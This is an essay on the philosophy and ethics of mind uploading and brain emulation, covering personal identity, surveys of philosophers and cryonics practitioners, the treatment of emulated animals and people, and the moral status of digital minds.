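The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider think that gradual uploading is no safer than instant uploading. They argue against instant uploading on the grounds that a person would jump from a skull to a computer without passing through the space between, and objects do not move like that. Chalmers replies that some objects do, such as a university moved to another town by decree or a database moved between machines. His examples show that some objects can jump, but they may not persuade someone who thinks that people are more like rocks than universities.

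Corabi and Schneider object to gradual uploading by supposing that surgeons upload one person to two places at once. They argue that continuity of consciousness would then lead to two people, so it cannot guarantee identity. Chalmers replies that the new parts stay connected to the old brain throughout, so two sets of parts doing the same job would at first form one system. If the sets later separated, this would be another case of fission, like slowly splitting the brain of someone who is awake. Chalmers seems right, but Corabi and Schneider are then partly right too. If a stream of consciousness can split, continuity secures identity only when the stream does not split, and Dave's survival again depends on whether someone else is running a second copy.

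Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, agree that either both methods preserve the person or neither does, but hope that both do. They compare cases in which the finished artificial brain is identical down to the last atom. A brain built from a scan might differ from an instantly replaced one only in being a few metres further away. But replacement also moves each neuron's work, by roughly 10 to 100 microns, and it would be arbitrary to say that a person can survive a jump of microns but not of metres. They make the same argument about speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days requires replacing 10,000 neurons a second, and replacing it in a day requires a million a second. Any cutoff between a safe speed and a fatal one would be arbitrary, and they find it hard to make sense of a gradual blend of the old person and a new one.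 They conclude that neither distance nor speed affects whether the person survives.

The twin case weakens this argument, because two brains can match atom for atom and still belong to different people. Identity depends on each brain's history, which differs between the methods. Weber adds that nearly everyone thinks the speed of replacement matters for ordinary things. A car survives having its parts replaced over many years, but if mechanics threw out every part and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car.

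Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier states bring about its later ones. If a statue by Michelangelo crumbled and someone put all the original matter back in place, he thinks the result would be a replica, because the link from the old statue's states to the new one's would be too weak. Gradual replacement keeps the link strong. Each new part joins a working whole and in time becomes one of its old parts. In Weber's toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If r parts change per unit of time, then once the process is under way 3r parts are new at any moment. The share of old parts, which stands for the level of immanent causation, is

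(100 − 3r) / 100.

This is 97% when r is 1, 85% when r is 5, 70% when r is 10, and zero if every part changes at once. So Weber concludes that gradual replacement leaves one brain that slowly turns to silicon, while instant replacement and scanning each destroy the brain and replace it with another. If people need the same brain to survive, they can survive only gradual replacement.

The model shows how speed could matter, but Weber assumes without argument that a new part needs time to count as an old one. A chip that copies a neuron perfectly does the neuron's whole job from the start, and it is unclear what else it must do to count. The original brain also determines a scanned copy's state, through the scan. Weber doesn't accept that causal route, as the wide psychological theory does, so his argument will persuade mainly those who already prefer the narrow theory. His argument also applies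 better to silicon neurons in a skull than to software, because it is hard to regard a program on a distant computer as the same piece of hardware as the brain, even after a slow takeover.

Weber accepts that at intermediate speeds there may be no fact about whether the person survives. He thinks people resist this because they imagine their survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience. But it may be possible even if nobody can imagine it.

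Michael Cerullo proposes that identity can branch, and Wiley and Koene endorse this view. On this view, Dave's mind splits when the technicians start DigiDave, and both branches continue it equally. This treats the two more evenly than a rule that favours the original brain. But the branches cannot both be numerically identical to Dave unless they are identical to each other, so "identity" here has to mean something closer to what Parfit calls survival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) explains that some supporters think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person. If so, DigiDave could not regard his own death as harmless just because BioDave lives on.

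### What people believe

The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked 931 professional philosophers about teletransportation, but not about uploading. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation, and 31% towards the view that they would die. According to Chalmers's summary, supporters of psychological theories of personal identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while supporters of biological theories favoured death by 70% to 12%.

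The 2020 PhilPapers survey included the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 27.5% of about 1,000 respondents chose survival and 54.2% chose death. On the teletransporter question, which went to everyone surveyed, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing these figures with those from 2009, because in 2020 they surveyed a broader group and counted the answers differently.

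Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 23% completed the survey. A random sixth of the respondents had to answer the question about uploading, and the rest could choose to. The volunteers do not seem to have distorted the result much, since those who had to answer also judged uploading to be death rather than survival by about two to one.

The majority for death may not mean that most respondents were pessimistic about identity. Some probably doubted that an emulation would be conscious at all, which may be why fewer chose survival for uploading than for a teletransporter that rebuilds a living brain. The wording also leaves open whether the replacement is gradual or instant, so someone who agreed with Weber could not give a single answer. A follower of Parfit might want to reject both options, though respondents could write in alternatives.

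People who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, a field they call biostasis, are much more hopeful. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to take a survey, and 22 replied. Sixteen at least leaned towards the view that an optimally performed emulation would revive them and allow their experience to continue, five leaned the other way and one was unsure. Those who would never want biostasis answered as they thought someone who had signed up for it would. The sample is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field are likely to be optimistic about it, partly because some have money at stake.

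*The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* asked how much respondents cared about their future selves, which is closer to Parfit's question than asking whether they would be the same person. Of the respondents, 43% said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves now.

Surveys like these show which views people take seriously and which beliefs tend to go together. They would be evidence about survival itself only if philosophers tended to converge on the truth, and Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that they do. Asking emulations would not help either. One of the practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about having survived, and one of a sceptic would probably be upset. Chalmers expects most people to regard gradual uploading as survival once their friends have been through it. That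 would not settle the question, because, as with consciousness, they would believe it whether or not their friends had survived.

### Preserving a brain for later

These arguments already matter to people deciding whether to have their brains or whole bodies preserved after death. Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, reports that about half a dozen companies offer this service. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 and stores more than 250 people. Researchers in the field now tend to hope to emulate the preserved brain rather than revive it.

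Nobody can do either yet, and preserved brains may not keep enough information. According to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, 312 neuroscientists largely agreed that memories have a physical basis that does not depend on continuing activity, but did not agree on what that basis is. Costandi describes a survey of more than 300 American doctors, whose median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival. McKenzie's practitioners gave a higher estimate for a more demanding outcome, an average 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. They gave 53% to rebuilding the body molecule by molecule and 23% to repairing its cells.

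A preserved brain is inactive, so future doctors would have to revive it before they could upload it gradually while its owner stayed conscious. Chalmers compares this revival to waking someone from a long coma. Making an emulation directly from the preserved tissue would be destructive uploading with a long delay. On Weber's view the emulation would be a copy, but on the wide psychological theory it could be the original person. Chalmers also imagines technicians making several emulations from scans and later reviving the brain itself. A pessimist would say that only the revived brain was the original person, while an optimist could treat the emulations and the revived brain as the results of fission.

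Someone who waits until legal death to be preserved, and wrongly believes that emulation is survival, loses money and may have had false hope, but loses no years of life. McKenzie and colleagues say that starting earlier would give the best preservation. If the law allowed that, a patient who chose it under the same mistaken belief would also lose whatever life they had left.

The choice of preservation method also matters. One technique uses aldehydes, which hold the brain's fine structure in place by linking its molecules together. Some people in the field worry that this rules out biological revival, though most of the practitioners thought that sufficiently advanced nanotechnology could undo the links. Someone who thinks people would survive uploading has reason to choose whichever method preserves the most detail, while someone who thinks they wouldn't has reason to choose the one most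 likely to let the brain itself work again, and to leave instructions that it not be sliced up for scanning.

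## What is owed to emulated animals and people

Even if DigiDave is not Dave, he may still be someone. If he can feel pain, hurting him is wrong for the same reason that hurting Dave is. His moral status therefore depends much more on whether he has experiences than on whose life he is continuing, and nobody can yet prove whether he has them. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) considers how people should behave in the meantime. Much of its argument concerns animals, which researchers will probably emulate before they emulate people.

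### Virtual laboratory animals

Laboratories might one day test drugs on emulated mice instead of living ones. This would spare many animals but not all, because mapping a brain destroys it and researchers have to check the model against recordings from live animals. The emulated mice might also suffer, because a model that can replace a mouse in an experiment has to resemble it closely.

Sandberg therefore proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Under his principle of assuming the most, people should treat an emulation as if it could have the mental properties of the original. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy. He argues that someone who pinches an emulated mouse's tail acts as cruelly as someone who pinches a real one's. This judgment of the person could be true even if the emulation felt nothing,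 but under his principle people should also treat the emulation as if it could feel the pinch.

Researchers who followed the principle could give an emulated mouse virtual painkillers, changing the model as a drug would change the brain, or leave out its pain system altogether. Either method would matter little in an experiment that has nothing to do with pain, but it would ruin a test of a new painkiller, which needs an animal that feels pain. It might also fail unnoticed, since a model that no longer flinches may still feel pain.

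The principle doesn't account for how likely an emulation is to suffer or how often someone runs it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an emulated mouse is sentient (able to feel things such as pain), and a laboratory runs a painful test on it 10,000 times. The expected number of sufferers is 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, compared with one if the laboratory ran the test once on a real mouse. At these odds, the emulation is the worse choice from the eleventh run onwards. The figure of 1,000 is an average. Every run uses the same model, so there is a 90% chance that nothing suffers and a 10% chance of suffering in all 10,000 runs.

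If the laboratory would otherwise have used 10,000 real mice, however, the emulation cuts the expected number of sufferers by nine tenths. Rules that made emulations as hard to use as animals would give laboratories less reason to switch, so more real mice would be used. Assuming the most is a sensible way to treat an emulation that already exists, but a poor way to choose between an emulation and an animal. Relying on expected numbers is also risky, because a small probability multiplied by a large enough population can outweigh almost anything. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, considers whether the combined interests of insects or AI systems could outweigh those of humanity on such reasoning.

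Giving an emulation the same legal protections as the original may also do little to protect it. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. Sandberg's principle avoids this gap because it is about what an animal can feel, but a law that simply extended existing protections to emulations would keep it.

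### The flies of 2026

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly of March 2026, has said it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, told The Verge in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that the fly is already "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc." The model responds to inputs that stand for smells and tastes, but a smoke alarm also responds to smoke without smelling it. Eon itself calls the model's visual activity "decorative". Anyone who agrees with Andregg also has to ask what the company owes its fly.

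Sandberg's principle probably does not cover this model. It tells people to assume that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original, but Eon's fly is not a faithful emulation, and it combines data from several animals, so it has no single original. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has a method better suited to such cases. His *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) suggests asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. A sentience candidate is a system we have reason to think may be sentient, while an investigation priority falls short of that but deserves further study. According to *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blogger's summary of his views, Birch considers the roundworm *C. elegans* an investigation priority and so treats an emulation of it as one too. A faithful emulation of a more complex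 animal, such as a fly, might be a sentience candidate, but the present fly models are too crude to inherit that status from the fly.

The question reached a wider public in September, when hobbyists began to experiment with the new map of the male fly's nervous system. Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, describes virtual flies that played Doom, traded bitcoin and cut doner kebab, and one that retired to a "fruit fly heaven". Reddit users debated whether any of this was wrong, and one suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. Mineault, who reported that suggestion, replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned a single track and made little use of what was on the screen, so showing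 such a fly something frightening would have very little effect on it.

Mineault's technical points justify a very low estimate of the chance that these flies feel anything. They also rule out the main argument that the flies do feel something, Chalmers's replacement argument, which applies only to close functional duplicates. They don't quite justify certainty that the flies feel nothing, because nobody knows which features of a brain produce experience.

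Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks the flies are unlikely to be sentient. He doesn't want the games to stop, but their lack of respect bothers him, because people who get used to treating a fly's connectome as a toy may later do the same with a cat's or a human baby's. Immanuel Kant similarly thought that cruelty to animals was wrong because of what it does to the people who practise it. Webb offers no evidence that careless play with fly models will make anyone careless later, so this is a reason for good habits rather than a ban. He also says that scientists have bred and used countless millions of real fruit flies, which have a much better claim to our concern than the models.

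### Consent, copies and deletion

Sandberg extends the same caution to people. He thinks a human emulation's suffering would be as bad as any other human's, and that it is better to assume emulated people have feelings and rights than to assume they don't. Unlike a mouse, an emulated person could answer questions about whether it was conscious and in pain, and Sandberg expects the answers to be philosophically relevant. They may be less useful than he hopes, for the same reason as the report of Chalmers's patient.

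Making a human emulation would probably destroy the original brain, which Live Science compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A volunteer could accept that risk for themselves. But if the pessimists about personal identity are right, the emulation is a different person, who remembers consenting but never did. Parents also create people without their consent, but children don't have a false memory of giving it.

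Poor scans could leave early emulations confused or in pain, and Sandberg thinks the makers would have a duty to look after them. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes him as saying that we may not switch off an emulation if we would be forbidden to pull the plug on a biological human in the same condition. Laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" who need expensive care and contribute nothing to the research. Researchers could pause them and store the files until someone knew how to repair them. This seems kinder than deletion, but the result for the patients is the same if nobody ever restarts them.

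Even a temporary pause can do harm. Someone whose emulation stops for ten years notices no gap, but returns to find that their children have grown up. Running the emulation slowly would have a similar effect. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked whether emulated people would have a right to run in real time, so that they could keep up with everyone else.

Deletion is harder to judge, because death is bad for several reasons that usually come together. It may hurt, and it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. Sandberg points out that an emulation could suffer a partial death, in which it is destroyed and then restored from a backup without its more recent memories. Losing an hour this way seems minor, but losing twenty years would be a disaster. Restoring a backup also does not undo earlier pain. If an emulated volunteer undergoes an agonizing experiment and technicians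 then replace him with yesterday's copy, he still suffered, even though nobody remembers the agony. Sandberg leaves open whether it would be moral to volunteer.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), opposes the irreversible destruction of thoughts, knowledge and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He finds deleting an emulated brain abhorrent if it is the last copy, but not necessarily otherwise. This distinction seems right for a copy made a second ago. But two copies that have lived apart for a year have different memories and perhaps different friends, so each is the only copy of the person it has become.

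If copies never diverge, it is unclear how many people there are. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes an emulated human who lives in a sealed computer, in a simulated world rich enough to make the life worth living. Any randomness comes from a list of numbers fixed in advance, so a second run with the same list repeats the life exactly. Some philosophers would say that the second run adds a second stream of experience, and others that the same experience happens in two places. In the mouse example, if all 10,000 runs were exact repeats, the expected number of sufferers would be 1,000 counting every run, but 0.1 counting identical runs once.

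Counting identical runs once has the disturbing consequence that torturing someone would add no suffering to the world if an exact duplicate were already going through the same torture elsewhere. But counting each run separately requires a way to tell where one run stops and another starts. A computer might carry out every step on two processors at once, in case one fails, and it is unclear whether that is one run or two. One proposal is that such hardware could produce a fractional number of experiences. For ordinary purposes it seems safer to count every run, since wrongly treating separate runs as one would allow unlimited suffering to go uncounted.

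Copying would also cause trouble for laws that assume a person can't be duplicated. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage binds both copies, and whether each is guilty of a crime committed before they split. If every copy could vote, a candidate could win an election by copying supporters.

### Protecting people who live on someone else's computer

Anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could erase it, alter it, or copy it without its knowledge. Sandberg suggests strict privacy rules, encryption and tamper-resistant hardware. He would also give emulated people ownership or legal protection of the machines they run on, which are in a sense their bodies. Chomanski objects that the officials who enforced these rules would be no more trustworthy than the people they were supposed to restrain.

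To work out when it is permissible to create someone so vulnerable, Chomanski imagines a genie making an offer to a man called Balthasar. The genie will let a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar change the child's personality, mood and intelligence, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Accepting is permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where everyone enjoys cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski concludes that the ethics of creating emulations depends largely on what would stop others from exploiting them.

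Governments could license the makers of emulations, inspect their work and punish abuse. Chomanski doubts this would be enough, citing studies in which child protection investigations had no measurable effect on children's wellbeing. He prefers competition. Emulated people could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or choose their citizenship and pay taxes to whichever country treated them best. If an agency neglected its clients, they could leave. Emulated animals can't sign contracts, so he would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. He admits that those outsiders would profit from abuse, and hopes that companies insuring the makers would limit the temptation.

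Competition might well improve protection for emulated people who are free to leave, but they need protection mainly to secure that freedom. The owner of the computer could withhold an emulation's wages, stop it from contacting the agencies or edit it until it no longer wanted to leave. Someone has to enforce its right to leave before any market can help, so Chomanski's proposal still needs the public institutions he distrusts. It works best for people who arrange their protection before they are scanned, which he notes would be simple if uploading preserves identity.

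### From emulations to other digital minds

Emulations also matter to the debate about software that copies nobody's brain. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They think that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. What a being is made of matters only if it affects those. Applied to emulations, their view gives the following argument:

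1. Beings with the same psychological and social properties deserve the same moral consideration.
2. A faithful emulation of a person could have the same psychological and social properties as a person.
3. So a faithful emulation could deserve the same moral consideration as a person.
4. A faithful emulation is software.
5. So being software does not rule out moral status.

Schwitzgebel and Garza count experiences as psychological properties, so someone who thinks no program could be conscious will reject the second premise. Otherwise the argument is hard to reject, because one possible case is enough to establish its conclusion. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, asked how likely it is that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer among the 66 respondents was 90%, and gradual replacement was one of the reasons they gave.

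The argument does not show that today's language models have moral status. A faithful emulation has the same claim to moral status as the person because it reproduces the causes of that person's behaviour. If it said it was in pain, the words would come from the same kind of process as the person's own, and a functionalist could believe them. A language model learns to produce text like what people have written. It might write "I am in pain" because people often write that in similar contexts, whether or not it is in pain. The lifelike walk of the virtual fly with a worm's connectome was also poor evidence, because similar behaviour can have different causes.

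Some philosophers think that a system's inputs and outputs alone settle whether it has a mind. Even on this view, a language model would be equivalent to a particular person only if it responded as that person would in every situation, and a model trained on the person's diary would not. Language models might still have some kind of experience, since training can produce internal processes that nobody designed. But a case for their moral status has to start from those processes, not from the fact that an emulation would also be software.

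The moral stakes are easier to see with an emulation than with a language model. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, want AI developers to avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. One of their examples is an emulation called Emma. Developers commonly confine an AI system, monitor its internal activity, retrain it to have different goals and shut it down if it misbehaves. If Emma has the moral status of a human being, doing these things to her looks like imprisonment, invasion of privacy, brainwashing and killing. They wouldn't always be wrong, since societies imprison dangerous people, but developers would need the kind of justification they would need to do them to a person.

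### Can something that can be copied matter?

In *AIs are not people* (2026), Belrose, a former AI researcher, argues that software can never be conscious or have moral status because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly. A living thing, Belrose says, instead organizes itself and accumulates experiences that nobody can undo.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. They say this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when resources are scarce. Belrose warns against this outcome and takes it as one reason to deny that such minds matter. It is a better reason not to create them in large numbers, since a being's needs can be real even when they are inconvenient for us.

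A more basic problem with the argument about copying is that copying doesn't make pain any less painful. Suppose someone invented a machine that could duplicate a living woman and restore her to the state she was in yesterday. It would be very odd if she stopped mattering when the inventor switched on the machine, or if a burn hurt her less because someone could later erase it. Copying can still change how much deletion destroys, as Aaronson's view implies.

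Belrose could reply that no such machine is possible. Aaronson takes seriously the idea that brains depend on quantum details that nobody could copy. If that idea is right, people, unlike programs, cannot be copied even in principle. Belrose would still need to show that experience depends on those details.

Belrose also argues that history matters, since a real banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in its history. But a banknote is real because of who issued it, and pain doesn't seem to depend on anything similar. An emulation would also have a history, because its structure would come from a brain that grew and learned. If its connections could change, it would keep learning until someone intervened. Belrose's remaining objection is that an outside program controls a computer completely, while an organism has purposes of its own. If that prevents a computer from being conscious,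 it does so whether or not anyone can make a copy.
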